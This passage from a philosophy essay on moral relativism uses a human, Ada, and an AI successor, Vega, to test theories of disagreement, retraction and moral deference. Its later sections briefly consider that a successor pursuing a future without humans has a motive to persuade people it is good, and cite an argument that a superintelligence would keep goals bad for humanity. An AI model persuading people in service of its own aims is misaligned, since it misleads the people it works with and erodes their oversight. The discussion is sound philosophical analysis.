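His treatment of "ought" comes close to morality, but it makes the word depend on the assessor's information, not the assessor's values. People with different information about where the trapped miners are can therefore give different answers about what to do. Fixing the information also fixes the ranking of the available acts. Ada and Vega have the same information, so if they disagreed about what Vega ought to do, at most one of them would be right under this version of the theory.

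Elizabeth Harman took this to mean that he believed in a single moral truth. MacFarlane replied that he takes no stand on moral relativism in the book. He had kept the ranking fixed because he wanted to study one kind of relativity at a time, not because he had a decisive argument against the other kind. If someone added a normative standard to the theory and used the speaker's, the result would be the kind of relativism that Gilbert Harman defended. MacFarlane thinks using the assessor's standard would be better, and that his framework therefore gives moral relativists an improved formulation that resists some of the usual objections.

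However, he doesn't think his arguments about "tasty" carry over to moral words. Claims about taste seem obviously subjective in some way. People call a food tasty when they like it, even when they know others don't, and the remaining problem is to describe this subjectivity correctly. He finds objectivism much easier to defend for words such as "virtuous" and "morally right".

MacFarlane also distinguishes the claim that a language *could* contain words governed by an assessor rule from the partly empirical claim that English *does*. In his replies, he compares adding contexts of assessment to a theory of meaning with adding a question-mark key to a typewriter, which lets people write new things, both sense and nonsense. So our being able to state an assessor rule for "good" is no evidence that anyone follows it.

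### What a moral version would have to show

Stojanovic's *(Metaethical) Relativism* lists Kölbel, Brogaard, Beebe, Karl Schafer and Andy Egan alongside MacFarlane as contributors to this family of moral theories, though Brogaard, for one, uses the speaker's standard. Anyone defending an assessor rule for "good" would need a reason to prefer it to objectivism as well as to contextualism.

When John takes back what he said about genital cutting and says "I was mistaken", his behaviour is a problem for ordinary contextualism but not for objectivism, since an objectivist would expect anyone who finds that a claim is false to take it back. The same is true when Ada answers Vega with "That's false". MacFarlane has a separate argument against objectivism about "tasty". If tastiness were an objective property, then people's ordinary method of deciding what is tasty, which is to see whether they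 like it, would be radically defective. A moral relativist would need a similar argument from how people decide what is good, but liking an outcome does not usually seem to be enough.

MacFarlane suggested an indirect argument from taste to morality. "Tasty" seems to mean the same as "tastes good". If "tasty" depends on the assessor because "good" does, then "good person" and "good action" may depend on the assessor too. But the dependence might come from "tastes" instead.

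In *Talking about appearances*, Rudolph tested this with remarks that evaluate nothing. After eating the same cake, Alex says that it tastes vegan and Briana says that it doesn't. Briana can naturally answer "No", and a bystander cannot accept both remarks as accurate. Yet neither speaker seems simply mistaken, as one would be if they were arguing about whether the cake *is* vegan. The same thing happens when one person says that a dress looks blue and black and another says that it looks white and gold. Remarks about what is tasty also behave this way. Rudolph concludes that they do so because "tasty" is connected with experience, and that explaining this doesn't require anything special about evaluation.

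This weakens the inference from "tasty" to "good action", since Ada and Vega are not reporting how F tastes or looks to them. Rudolph (2022) adds in *Differences of Taste* that "tastes good" does not always mean "tasty". Someone may be able to identify good wines by their taste without enjoying them.

Another of Rudolph's examples is more promising for the moral relativist. Alvin and Brian watch an amateur swimmer named Dev. Alvin, impressed by Dev's technique, says that Dev swims like a professional. Brian, who keeps noticing Dev's mediocre speed, says that Dev doesn't. They know the same facts about Dev and about professional swimmers, but they differ over how to combine technique and speed into one judgment. Rudolph finds the same mixture of conflict and apparent faultlessness here, and it does not depend on a difference in experience. Ada and Vega are in much the same position, because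 they agree on F's ratings but weigh them differently. Still, Rudolph stresses that these patterns do not show that relativism explains them correctly. An objectivist could say that Ada and Vega have a fact to disagree about, while Alvin and Brian do not.

A moral version would also have to explain how people treat standards they have given up. *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction* (Santos, 2017) discusses an observation by Filippo Ferrari and Dan Zeman. If Hillary once said barnacles were tasty and now finds them awful, she takes back her remark but sees nothing wrong with her old tastes. If Paula once said bullfighting was not wrong and now finds it despicable, we expect her to be ashamed of having thought so. The retraction norm requires both to take back what they said but does not explain why only Paula should condemn her former standard.

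Santos replies that the contrast is only in how often each reaction occurs. Someone can decide that lying is permissible without blaming her younger self for thinking it wrong, and someone can scorn anyone who doesn't enjoy a famous chef's beef Wellington. On this view, strong condemnation is more common in moral cases because people tend to think that moral claims apply to everyone. But an objectivist would say that people think this because it is true, so the explanation does not favour relativism.

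An assessor relativist could instead answer that moral standards, unlike tastes, also evaluate the actions people take because of their standards. If Ada came to hold Vega's weights, she would judge F to be good and see that her old weights had led her to work against it. She would then have reason to regret her old weights without thinking they were wrong from every point of view.

It is harder to explain why Ada might hope to improve her weights. MacFarlane considers a food lover who worries that relativism about taste leaves her nothing to aspire to. He answers that she can coherently want tastes that bring her more pleasure or a better life. But she cannot coherently think that someone else's tastes are better at picking out what is actually tasty, because she judges what is tasty by her own. A similar limit is more troubling for morality, because people who want better values often want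 to be right about more things, not only to have values that are more rewarding to live by.

A relativist can partly accommodate this hope by using the standard an assessor would reach after careful reflection instead of her current one. Ada could then suspect that her present weights are wrong. In the example, though, reflection would not change her weights. She could still find an error in her arithmetic or in F's ratings, but she could not coherently suspect that 5, 4 and 1 were the wrong weights for telling which futures are good.

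## Whether relative accuracy restores the disagreement

Under assessor relativism, Ada can call Vega's verdict on F inaccurate. But she must also grant that Vega broke no rule in asserting it, that Vega can answer every challenge she makes, and that nothing could show the verdict to be wrong from Vega's perspective. Vega can say the same about her. Someone might conclude that Ada and Vega merely have different standards, and that the word "inaccurate" adds nothing to that difference.

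MacFarlane reserves the name "relativism" for views on which two judgments can genuinely disagree and yet both be, in some sense, correct. Critics dispute both the shared correctness and the disagreement. Ferrari argues that relativists cannot regard an opponent's judgment as on a par with their own. Ada, for instance, has to count her verdict as accurate and Vega's as inaccurate. Other critics think the two judgments do not genuinely disagree. Crispin Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, reports that most theorists now reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, even about taste and comedy.

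### Nearby cities and throbbing rooms

Dreier argues that the formal part of relativism cannot settle whether people with different standards disagree, because three rival theories assign almost the same mathematical object to a moral sentence. For "F is good", that object is a function that takes a standard and returns the claim that F passes by that standard. A contextualist treats the function as the sentence's meaning and holds that speakers assert the claim it returns for their own standard. A relativist holds that speakers assert or deny the function itself. Gibbard's expressivism uses complete plans instead of standards but has the same structure. If two of these theories can explain disagreement and the third can't, the explanation must come from something other than this shared structure.

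Dreier's first example is the word "nearby". Andy Egan, in Canberra, judges that Sydney is nearby, and someone in Boston judges that it is not. We could say that Egan accepts and the Bostonian rejects the same claim, whose truth varies with location, and we could define accuracy by the assessor's location. Then no assessor could count both judgments as accurate. The proof that Ada's and Vega's verdicts are never both accurate works here too, yet Egan and the Bostonian plainly don't disagree.

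MacFarlane can answer that nobody uses "nearby" this way, since people in Boston don't tell people in Canberra that they are wrong about what is nearby. So Dreier invents a practice that does follow the assessor's rule, in which people say "It is throbby in here" when they have a headache. When someone without a headache challenges the remark, the speaker holds his head and reaches for the ibuprofen to show that it was accurate from his own perspective. The two follow MacFarlane's rules for challenge and response, but they don't disagree, because both know that one of them has a headache and the other does not. Dreier concludes that the rules yield a disagreement only if the states of mind behind the assertions are already of a kind that people can disagree with.

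Expressivists have the same gap. Suppose Judith does not think that you ought to write an invitation by hand. She may have no view, she may think that you ought not to, or she may think that either way is fine. Expressivists can treat having no view as having no plan, and thinking that you ought not to as planning not to write by hand, but they have no plan that matches thinking either way is fine. A set containing some plans to write by hand and some plans to print represents someone who is undecided, whereas a person who thinks either way is fine has made up her mind. An expressivist could say that Judith *disagrees* with anyone who thinks handwriting is required, but this uses the notion of disagreement that the theory was supposed to explain.

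Baker's *The Role of Disagreement in Semantic Theory* (2014) offers relativists some help. Baker thinks that every theory has to find some incompatibility between the beliefs of people who disagree, but can describe it in its own terms. Suppose that "It's raining" expresses a claim whose truth varies with place, and that Bob accepts it in London while Carol rejects it in Manchester. A relativist about weather reports can say that people disagree about whether it's raining only if their beliefs concern the same place, so Bob and Carol do not disagree. Similarly, a relativist about "good" can say that judgments about what is nearby concern the speaker's location, while judgments about what is good do not concern the speaker's standard.

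That handles the "nearby" case but not the "throbby" case, because Dreier stipulates that the headache game follows the assessor's rule. The relativist still has to explain what moral verdicts have that headaches lack. Dreier tentatively suggests that moral verdicts express preferences, or something close to them. Ada could not add a preference for F to her existing preferences without becoming incoherent, but she could get a headache without changing her mind about anything. As Dreier points out, though, a contextualist can say this too. If he is right, attitudes explain why Ada and Vega are opposed, and the assessor's rule explains at most why Ada may reject what Vega says.

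### Right by different moralities

Ragnar Francén raised a related objection to Max Kölbel's relativism, which holds that people ought not to believe claims that are untrue from their own perspective. Kölbel's example is a dispute between Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart over whether it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent great public harm. No perspective makes both answers true, so neither man could accept the other's answer without changing his mind. In a passage that Dreier quotes from Francén's dissertation, *Metaethical Relativism*, Francén replies that Kant and Smart may still agree that the punishment is wrong from Kant's perspective and not wrong from Smart's. He thinks the disagreement disappears much as it does under contextualism, since Kölbel's theory makes their assertions *concern* different moralities, just as contextualism makes them *about* different things.

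Ada and Vega agree that F passes on Vega's weights and fails on Ada's, but MacFarlane's version of relativism has an answer that Kölbel's lacks. Under the assessor's rule, Vega's assertion is not about Vega's weights or any other particular standard. A third party like Sami can accept every fact about whose standard F meets and still have to decide whether F is good.

This answers the objection as Francén first put it. But he also thinks that people's sense of disagreement is more stable in moral disputes than in disputes about taste, and that the new relativism improves on contextualism only for the less stable kind. If Ada thinks that Vega is wrong about F, she may well mean wrong from any point of view, including Vega's own, and assessor relativism cannot support that claim. By Baker's reasoning, an objectivist who defined disagreement as requiring such a mistake would be begging the question.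 Francén's point depends instead on what people firmly believe about moral disputes, which is partly a question for experiments.

In his dissertation, Francén finds the argument from disagreement against relativism inconclusive, and he suggests that different analyses may be correct for different people's moral judgments. One human might then use "good" in a sense that Vega could be wrong about from every point of view, while another human might not.

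### When distance removes a disagreement

Under MacFarlane's rule, Ada assesses Vega's verdict by the facts of Vega's world but her own standard. Why shouldn't she use Vega's standard as well? A debate about people in different possible worlds helps show what depends on the answer.

MacFarlane thinks that Jane and June don't disagree about how many moons Mars has, because it has two in Jane's world and three in June's. Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne think that they do. They argue that if Mars had had three moons, Jane would have denied that it had two, and so would have disagreed with what she actually said. Moruzzi and Volpe (2019), in *Interworld Disagreement*, reply that Jane would have rejected the *proposition* she actually accepts, but would not have disagreed with her actual *assertion*, because each assertion fits the world in which she makes it. They also argue that two people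 can disagree with each other's beliefs only if they inhabit the same world, just as two people can marry only if they do.

By this test, Ada's death before anyone builds Vega makes no difference, because both belong to the same world and judge the same future. But if Ada said "Things are going badly" about her own century and Vega said "Things are going well" about a later one, both could be right. If nobody ever built Vega, Ada could still reject what Vega would have said, but Vega would have made no actual judgment for her to disagree with.

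Moruzzi and Volpe also discuss a case in which a difference of worlds looks unimportant. Daria accepts that Port Stanley is in the Falklands, and Maria, in another world, rejects it. They seem to disagree if the two worlds have the same geography, but not if Port Stanley is somewhere else in Maria's world. The difference of worlds matters only if the worlds differ in the respect at issue, which here is Port Stanley's location.

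Suppose standards worked in the same way. Ada's and Vega's standards match on future G, which scores 100 on both sets of weights. If Vega made an arithmetic mistake and denied that G was good, Ada would disagree with Vega. But their standards do not match on F, so they would not disagree about F. Ada and Vega could then disagree only when one of them had made a mistake by their own standard, and fundamental disagreement would be impossible.

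The relativist therefore has to say that standards don't work like worlds. The formal theory allows either treatment, so the reason has to come from what people do. People tell those with different moral standards that they are wrong, but nobody would tell June that she was wrong about Mars in her own world.

### Challenges that cannot succeed

Sebastiano Moruzzi, in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, doubts that relativism makes sense of this practice. Suppose Ann and Mary taste the same cappuccino, and Ann says it tastes good while Mary says it is horrible. According to MacFarlane, Mary's denial challenges Ann to defend her assertion. But Ann could see the force of the challenge only by adopting Mary's taste. Moruzzi compares this to rejecting a claim because of evidence available only to people who have already decided to reject it. Mary can point out that the coffee is bitter, but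 Ann will answer "Exactly!" Ada's challenges to Vega fail in the same way.

Relativists can reply that arguments about taste do end in such stalemates, as the theory predicts. Moruzzi answers that if so, it would be simpler to say that Ann and Mary are expressing preferences. Relativists can also point out that people sometimes disagree about things nobody could ever find out. Moruzzi answers that parties to such a dispute should still aim to cooperate in settling it, and he cannot see what Ann and Mary would be cooperating on.

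His second argument is more relevant to Ada and Vega, because it concerns speakers who know how their words work. Suppose a relativist persuades Ann and Mary that relativism is true. They now realise that no challenge can succeed unless it changes the other person's standard. Moruzzi thinks that, if they are rational, they will stop arguing. If believing something involves being prepared to make and answer such challenges, they should also stop having opinions about the cappuccino. So relativism can explain why people argue about taste only by supposing that they don't understand their own words, a drawback it shares with contextualism.

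The argument about belief is the weaker of the two. Besides preparing her for debate, Ada's belief that F is not good leads her to warn people about F and work against it. She has no reason to give up that belief just because she can't convince Vega. Parties can also disagree without ever speaking, so silence would not end their disagreement. And trying to change someone's standard may be a sensible reason to argue.

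The point about challenges is harder to dismiss, because MacFarlane explains relative accuracy by its role in conversation. In his 2006 paper, he considered a different explanation, that accuracy is the aim of assertion. He points out that a person's aims make her own context more important than anyone else's. Suppose two of Vega's assertions are accurate by Vega's standard, but only one is accurate by Ada's. Vega has achieved its aim in both cases, so the difference in accuracy by Ada's standard must matter in some other way.

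Moruzzi (2018) returns to the point about aims in *Truth relativism and Evans' challenge*, arguing that relativism leaves it unclear how people should act to achieve the goal of an assertion. If Ada knows that someone will persuade her to adopt Vega's weights next month, MacFarlane's first norm permits her to say today that F is not good, and his second will require her to take it back once she adopts them. She can follow both norms, but if she wants to make assertions that she will be able to stand by, she can't determine from them whether to speak now or wait.

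### What speakers would have to do

In an earlier paper, *Assessment-Sensitivity: The Manifestation Challenge* (2016), Wright asks how anyone could tell from people's behaviour that they follow the assessor's rule. If ordinary speakers' only relevant word is "true", something in how they use their language must show that they are judging by relative accuracy. It isn't enough that a theorist can describe the rule.

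Wright agrees with MacFarlane that only retraction could show this. But people also retract claims where nothing is relative. Wright imagines a climber on a misty ridge who sees a peak and says, "That could be the summit." That evening she looks at the map, finds that the summit isn't visible from where she stood, and takes the claim back. She may retract it only because she has learned that her evidence was misleading.

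A useful moral test would therefore change the standard and nothing else, as when Ada writes "F is not good" and later adopts Vega's weights. The theories make different predictions about what she should then accept:

| | Speaker's rule | Assessor's rule | Objectivism, if F is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wrote is false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She has to take it back | No | Yes | Yes |
| She broke the norm of assertion when she wrote it | No | No | Yes, perhaps blamelessly |

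Asking people whether Ada's old statement is false would not distinguish any of these theories from the others. Researchers would have to ask whether she can let the statement stand as a record of its time or owes it to people who rely on her word to withdraw it. If respondents said she could let it stand, that would favour the speaker's rule. If they said she had to withdraw it, they might be following the assessor's rule or be objectivists, so researchers would also need to ask whether she had done anything wrong in asserting it, even if she was not to blame.

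For another test, suppose Ada keeps her original weights in Vega's case. Under the assessor's rule, she can say that Vega's assertion is false but that Vega need not take it back. An objectivist who shares her verdict should say that Vega ought to take it back, whether or not Vega can see why. Most of the experiments with aliens did not test this difference, because they asked whether two judgments could both be correct.

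MacFarlane himself saw part of the difficulty of telling relativism from objectivism. In a note to the 2006 paper, he says that people with very different background assumptions can also get stuck arguing about an objective matter, each finding the other's proof worthless. In practice people act on *warranted* judgments of accuracy, and he admits that it is hard to separate relativity in what counts as accurate from relativity in what counts as good grounds.

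Wright thinks MacFarlane has also overlooked a rival view, which Wright calls minimalism. Minimalists say that calling a claim true adds almost nothing to making it. They explain a kind of talk by listing when people may make a claim and when they must withdraw it. For example, someone may call a pâté delicious if she enjoys it, but should reconsider if she has just brushed her teeth, if nobody else likes it, or if she learns how the farmer treated the geese. We could draw up a similar list for "good", with self-interest and hasty judgment among the reasons to reconsider. Wright asks what relative truth would still explain once we had the complete list and an account of what this kind of talk is for.

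A relativist can answer that the assessor's rule explains why the list includes an obligation to withdraw old claims when one's standard changes. That would make the relativist's theory simpler. But a minimalist can just add that obligation to the list, so evidence about retraction might rule out the speaker's rule without showing that moral truth is relative.

### What such words are for

Dreier, Moruzzi and Wright all ask, in different ways, why anyone would talk as the assessor's rule requires. MacFarlane answers that the discomfort of arguing pushes people to bring their standards together, and that shared standards have benefits, such as letting people enjoy each other's jokes. If people said only that foods taste good *to them* and that jokes amuse *them*, they would have much less to argue about, but they would also lose this pressure to agree. He mentions Allan Gibbard's suggestion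 that evolution may explain the discomfort, but is also prepared to treat it as a brute psychological fact.

This gives him a reply to the headache game. People can't give each other headaches or cure them by arguing, so a word that made them argue about headaches would be useless. "Nearby" is similar, because people can't make their locations match by arguing.

Dreier objects that the explanation is backwards. Ada will feel challenged by Vega's verdict only if she already regards it as disagreeing with hers, so the feeling can't be what makes it a disagreement. He also argues that people can disagree without needing to coordinate. Suppose two people have headaches and only one dose of painkiller is left. One thinks people ought to endure pain without drugs, and the other thinks they ought to take the drugs. They disagree but have no conflict over the dose, because only one of them wants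 it. If they came to agree that everyone should take painkillers, they would both want it.

MacFarlane can accept much of this if he is explaining why a language contains certain words rather than what each disagreement consists in. But then the purpose of those words depends on facts about the language's speakers, and Ada and Vega are an unusual pair.

Suppose first that Vega's designers have made its weights impossible to change. Ada can still argue with Vega in front of Sami, who might change his own weights. But if controversy pushes Ada and Vega to agree, Ada has to make all the changes. Something similar happens if Vega *could* change but doesn't mind being contradicted, because only Ada feels a discomfort that gives her a reason to end the disagreement. An arrangement that helps humans compromise with each other would therefore tend to draw them towards a successor's values.

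If Ada dies before Vega exists, Vega can't change her standard, but it might read her argument against F and adjust its own weights, as it once did when it raised its weight for friendship from 0 to 1. If Vega's weights are also fixed, their disagreement can't bring their standards any closer.

Their verdicts could still be incompatible, because a word can apply even where using it doesn't serve the word's purpose. If people first had colour words because these helped them find ripe fruit, "red" would still be true of a fire engine. In the same way, if the assessor's rule governs "good" in Ada's language, it applies to every verdict she can report with that word, including those it would be pointless to argue about.

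But the separation has a limit, because some practice has to make a rule the one people follow. Imagine a community of successors that all have Vega's weights and can never change them, so their standards never differ between speakers or over time. The speaker's rule and the assessor's rule would then give the same answer in every case among them, and nothing in their dealings with each other would show which rule they were following. Wright's question about their word would have no answer. Ada could still apply the assessor's rule to their verdicts, but only by relying on how humans use "good" and on a translation that gives the successors' word the same meaning.

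### Four accounts compared

Here is what each account gives Ada and Vega, with speaker relativism in its usual contextualist form and the attitude account as an addition to it:

| | Speaker relativism | Nonindexical contextualism | Attitude account | Assessor relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Ada and Vega deny and assert one claim? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can Ada truly call what Vega said false? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
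| Can she call Vega's assertion inaccurate? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can she call it inaccurate even by Vega's standard? | No | No | No | No |
| Where does the conflict lie? | Nowhere | In accepting and rejecting one claim | In what they want or plan | In accuracy, from each point of assessment |
| What do its defenders still have to show? | Why the two seem to disagree | Why this differs from "It is night" | Why Ada thinks Vega has said something false | That moral talk follows the assessor's rule |

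A relativist can accept both of the last two accounts. Ada's attitudes would explain why she resists F, and the assessor's rule would explain why she can also reject what Vega says about it. The accounts differ only if Vega calls F good without wanting it or planning for it. The attitude account then implies no conflict, while assessor relativism implies one, provided that Vega's word still means "good". But if a word must guide choices to mean "good", as Hare thought, then Vega's word does not mean "good" in this case, and there is no conflict for either account to explain.

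## What a successor's verdict tells a human

So far, Ada has known every fact that Vega knows. A human who met a real successor would probably know much less than it does and reason less well. Ada thinks that F is not good. If she were in that position, should she be less sure of this once she learned that a far more capable mind calls F good?

### Corrections that every view allows

Suppose Ada wrongly believes that friendship almost vanishes in F, and Vega, who has studied how the inhabitants would live, shows her that it would flourish. The correct rating for friendship is 10, not 1. Since Ada gives friendship a weight of 4, F's score on her weights rises from 14 to 50, which is just enough to pass. By her own standard, she should change her verdict. The correction hardly matters on Vega's weights, where F goes from 91 to 100.

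Realists and relativists of every kind can accept this. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a similar case between humans. John believes he ought to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, but he doesn't know which one that is, so he asks Stephanie, who works in the non-profit sector. Taking her word for it isn't suspicious, because she supplies a fact and John draws the moral conclusion himself.

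Vega might also see better than Ada what Ada's standard implies. In another of the paper's examples, John knows he should grade a disruptive student's essay on its merits but worries that he is too annoyed to do that, so he relies on Stephanie's opinion of what it deserves. Real human values are much harder to apply than three weights, and Ada could easily be biased or lose track of a long calculation. Lu describes proposals for artificial moral advisers that would gather facts, correct for bias and apply principles consistent with the user's own values. Vega could do this for Ada without sharing her values, just as Ada can work out F's score on Vega's weights. But Ada would have to trust Vega to be honest even though Vega wants F to happen.

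In these cases Ada learns from what Vega tells her about friendship or about her own standard. The bare verdict "F is good" is much less informative. Suppose Ada knows that F rates 0 for human continuation and 10 for discovery, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it rates 10 for friendship and an 80 percent chance that it rates 1. Vega would call F good either way, because discovery alone earns 90 points on Vega's weights. So Vega's verdict should not change Ada's estimate of F's friendship rating.

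Suppose that a well-informed neighbour who shares Ada's weights calls F good. Discovery gets only 10 points under those weights, so F passes only if friendship rates 10, and Ada should become almost certain that it does. The neighbour's verdict can therefore be more useful to Ada than Vega's, even if the neighbour knows far less.

### Testimony about goodness

If realism is true and "good" names the same property for everybody, Vega's verdict may be another kind of evidence, which Ada could treat as expert testimony about whether F has that property. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will come to share moral values, because both can discover those truths. Lu thinks a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human, could correct for many human biases and compare far more moral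 theories at once than humans can. If there are objective moral facts, Lu finds it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence would be much more likely than humans to discover them.

How much Ada should change her view depends on how reliable she thinks Vega is. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that F is not good, and thinks Vega gets such questions right 95 percent of the time, whatever the correct answer is. If Vega then says F is good, Ada's confidence that it is should rise from 10 percent to about 68 percent. If she thinks Vega would call F good whether or not it was, the verdict should not change her confidence.

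In this calculation, Vega's verdict is one piece of evidence that Ada combines with the evidence she already had. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends a similar approach to AI in expert domains generally, where an AI's output adds to a person's reasons rather than replacing her judgment.

Ada has no independent way to check the figure of 95 percent. Carter, in *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, quotes the philosopher Adam Elga, who defers completely to his local weather forecaster. When the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, so does he. Anyone can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but Ada can check Vega's record on goodness only against her own verdicts. Of the eight futures that rate 0 or 10 on each feature, Ada and Vega agree about five. She could count the other three as mistakes by Vega, but if she is the one who is wrong about goodness,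 that would leave her error uncorrected.

Palmira (2014) reports in *Why Truth-Relativists Should Be Non-Conformists* that Elga himself doubts that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can regard each other as equally reliable on the question. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help much either. People can often check a proof they could never have found, but once they have checked it, they no longer depend on anyone's word.

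Intelligence may not be enough to make Vega's aims good. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung points out that changing a goal is usually bad from the standpoint of that goal. Someone who wants his football team to win has a reason to keep that desire, because without it he might join the other side. By the same reasoning, Dung expects a superintelligence to keep final goals that are bad for humanity "regardless of its capacity for moral judgement". So Ada learns little about whether F is good from Vega's pursuit of it. She might learn more from a sincere judgment by Vega, but a successor that wants F also has a motive to persuade humans that F is good.

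Lu worries that realism encourages people to rely too much on a superintelligence whose goals might be as strange as spreading intelligence or stabilising the galaxy, and whose reasons might be too abstract for any human to follow. Lu thinks realists have little to offer people who decide not to trust such a system unquestioningly. But realists can think there is a fact about whether F is good and still doubt that Vega is good at finding it out. Lu mentions one reason for doubt, from Michal Klincewicz and Lily Frank, which is that an AI that looks for moral facts without a reliable way of knowing them may mistake a bias for a fact.

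Moral deference seems odd even among humans. Nobody objects if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him, but something seems to have gone wrong if John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie told him. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath asks how moral realists can explain this difference, since they think there are facts for an expert to report in both cases.

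*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the oddness to John's deferring to an *epistemic peer*, someone no better placed than he is to answer the question. If that is right, the further Vega is ahead of Ada, the less reason she has to feel uneasy about deferring to it. But Vega can share its knowledge and correct her reasoning. Once Ada has accepted all such corrections, as in the original example, the two are peers again, though their verdicts still differ. A realist who still wants her to defer has to claim that Vega has some further ability to recognise goodness.

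### When truth depends on a standard

If speaker relativism is true, Vega has said only that F passes on Vega's weights. Ada can be certain of that and remain just as sure that F fails on her own. Vega's intelligence makes no difference, just as Alistair's living in Colorado gives nobody else a reason to doubt their own address, however clever he is.

Vega's verdict could matter a little more if the relevant standard is the one Ada would have after careful reflection. Vega once gave friendship more weight after further thought, and a real human can't be certain that her own values would survive more thought. A more reflective mind's conclusions might hint at where hers would end up. Lu suggests that humans and AIs might converge on some moral judgments because both can test their views against reasons and counterexamples. But Vega's conclusions are evidence of where Ada's values would end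 up only if the two would reflect in similar ways from similar starting points.

Assessor relativism is harder to apply, because on that view Ada denies the claim that Vega asserts. Learning that a competent person denies what you believe often seems to be a reason for doubt. In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Many philosophers think that both should become less confident. When the other person is an expert, it seems even clearer that the novice should revise their belief.

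Carter argues that relativists cannot explain this. In his example, Libby thinks the comedian Bob Saget is funny and Eunice thinks he isn't, though they have watched the same programmes and are equally intelligent. If the truth of the claim also depends on a person's sense of humour, their shared viewing and equal intelligence don't make them equally likely to be right, and learning of the disagreement never requires either to revise her belief. Carter extends the argument to cases in which one party has better evidence and better judgment, since neither guarantees a better standard. Ada is in this position when she hears from Vega. Carter concludes that relativists preserve the usual role of disagreement in inquiry no better than contextualists do, but he leaves open whether this is enough reason to reject relativism.

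His "never" is too strong. Carter says that Eunice typically shares Libby's sense of humour, so Eunice's reaction gives Libby some reason to suspect that she has misjudged Saget by her *own* standard, perhaps because she was in an unusually good mood when she watched him. Carter rules out such a mistake by stipulating that the claim is true for Libby and false for Eunice. In ordinary life people don't know that in advance, so a relativist can give more weight to a verdict the more likely it is to come from a similar standard. Ada should therefore give her neighbour's verdict a lot of weight and Vega's almost none.

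Palmira thinks relativists should welcome the conclusion that people with different standards may keep their beliefs. On this view, the rational degree of confidence is the one closest to the truth, which for a relativist means the truth by one's own standard. Palmira measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, the square of the gap between a person's confidence in a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

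By Ada's standard, "F is good" is false. If her confidence in it is 0.1, her inaccuracy is 0.1², or 0.01. If she raised her confidence to 0.5 out of respect for Vega, her inaccuracy would rise to 0.25. By Vega's standard, the claim is true, so Vega does best by staying confident in it.

But the same argument would also justify overconfidence about splitting a bill. If the correct share is $43, the friend who got $43 would achieve the best Brier score by ignoring the friend who got $45. She should still become less sure, because she can't yet tell which of them added correctly. Similarly, Ada may stay as confident as she was only if she has good grounds for thinking that she has applied her own standard properly. She has such grounds when her standard is a sum of three products, but a human with less tidy values often wouldn't.

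In *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Dugas (2018) raises a related problem for Max Kölbel's relativism. One party can show another that she has misapplied her own standard. If neither has misapplied hers, they are left in the kind of stalemate that Moruzzi described. In other disputes, people can then argue about which standard is relevant. According to Dugas, Kölbel can't allow this because he denies that some standards of taste are better than others. In such a stalemate, Vega might change Ada's weights, but not by giving her evidence.

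### Better and worse standards

Some relativists allow that one moral standard can be better than another. They can treat moral disputes as metalinguistic negotiations, or arguments over how to use a word. Tim Sundell gives the example of someone baking cupcakes who uses "tasty" according to a standard unsuitable for the purpose. Her claim may be true by that standard, but she is still making a mistake.

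Moral words have a purpose too, since people use them to decide how to treat one another and what to hold each other responsible for. If another community's standard serves this purpose better, a dispute with its members can reveal a fault in one's own standard. If both standards serve it equally well, neither side has made a mistake. People usually don't know beforehand which case they are in, so a moral dispute between communities gives them some reason to think again, more than a quarrel about licorice does but less than a quarrel about a restaurant bill.

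The average answers about Pentars lay near the middle of the scale. They don't clearly support this intermediate position, because divided opinion or doubts about what the alien understood could also explain them.

On this account, Ada has a reason to examine Vega's weights, but not yet to adopt them. They might serve a society of successors extremely well but might not serve humans, who would be using "good" to guide their lives together while giving no weight to whether any of them survived. Ada and Vega may also disagree about what "better" means when they ask which standard would be better for a world that contains both humans and successors.

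### Lu on relativism and superintelligence

Lu makes two complaints about relativism. The first is that relativists can describe a superintelligence as a distinct "moral culture" whose values differ from human ones, but have no way to choose between the two. If the two clashed over the survival of humanity, Lu thinks a relativist could not do much.

Relativists have no argument that would make Vega give up F. But Ada ought to oppose F by her own standard, and she doesn't need a neutral one to act. Realists don't have an argument that is sure to move Vega either, and Lu agrees that they don't do much better than relativists.

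Lu also says that when human and AI ethics conflict, an AI would need either a further rule, such as giving priority to human consent, or a bargaining procedure, and that both presuppose a non-relative standard. Bargaining doesn't seem to presuppose one. Ada and Vega both prefer future G, which scores 100 on both sets of weights, to F. If G is possible, they can agree to bring it about, each for their own reasons. If it isn't, they might still compromise, provided each expects to do better that way than by fighting. A superintelligence that could easily get its way might have no reason to bargain, but that would be because of its power, not because morality is relative.

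Lu's second complaint is about the reasons for being a relativist. According to Lu, relativists refuse to fault people with different moral views because they think, "I would probably have reached the same verdicts if I had been raised in their culture." But no human can truly imagine having been raised as a superintelligence. Lu infers that relativism is too human-centred to explain how far human ethics and a superintelligence's ethics might diverge.

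Relativism doesn't need that premise. Lu's own definition of relativism, which is much like the usual one, leaves it out. The case for speaker relativism didn't depend on it either. Dreier appealed to the link between moral judgment and motivation, and Harman to a comparison with motion. A person on a platform can work out how a suitcase moves relative to a train without imagining having grown up on the train. Ada likewise did a sum to find that F scores 91 on Vega's weights.

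The premise wouldn't establish relativism anyway. Someone raised among people who believed the Earth was flat would probably have believed it too, and would have been wrong. People's upbringing may be a good reason not to *blame* them for their views, but it doesn't determine whether those views are true.

Lu's point about imagination does matter for what humans could know. If Vega's standard were too complicated for any human to follow, Ada could not check whether F met it. She might not even know whether Vega's word was best translated as "good". She could still judge F by her own standard if she could find out what F would be like.
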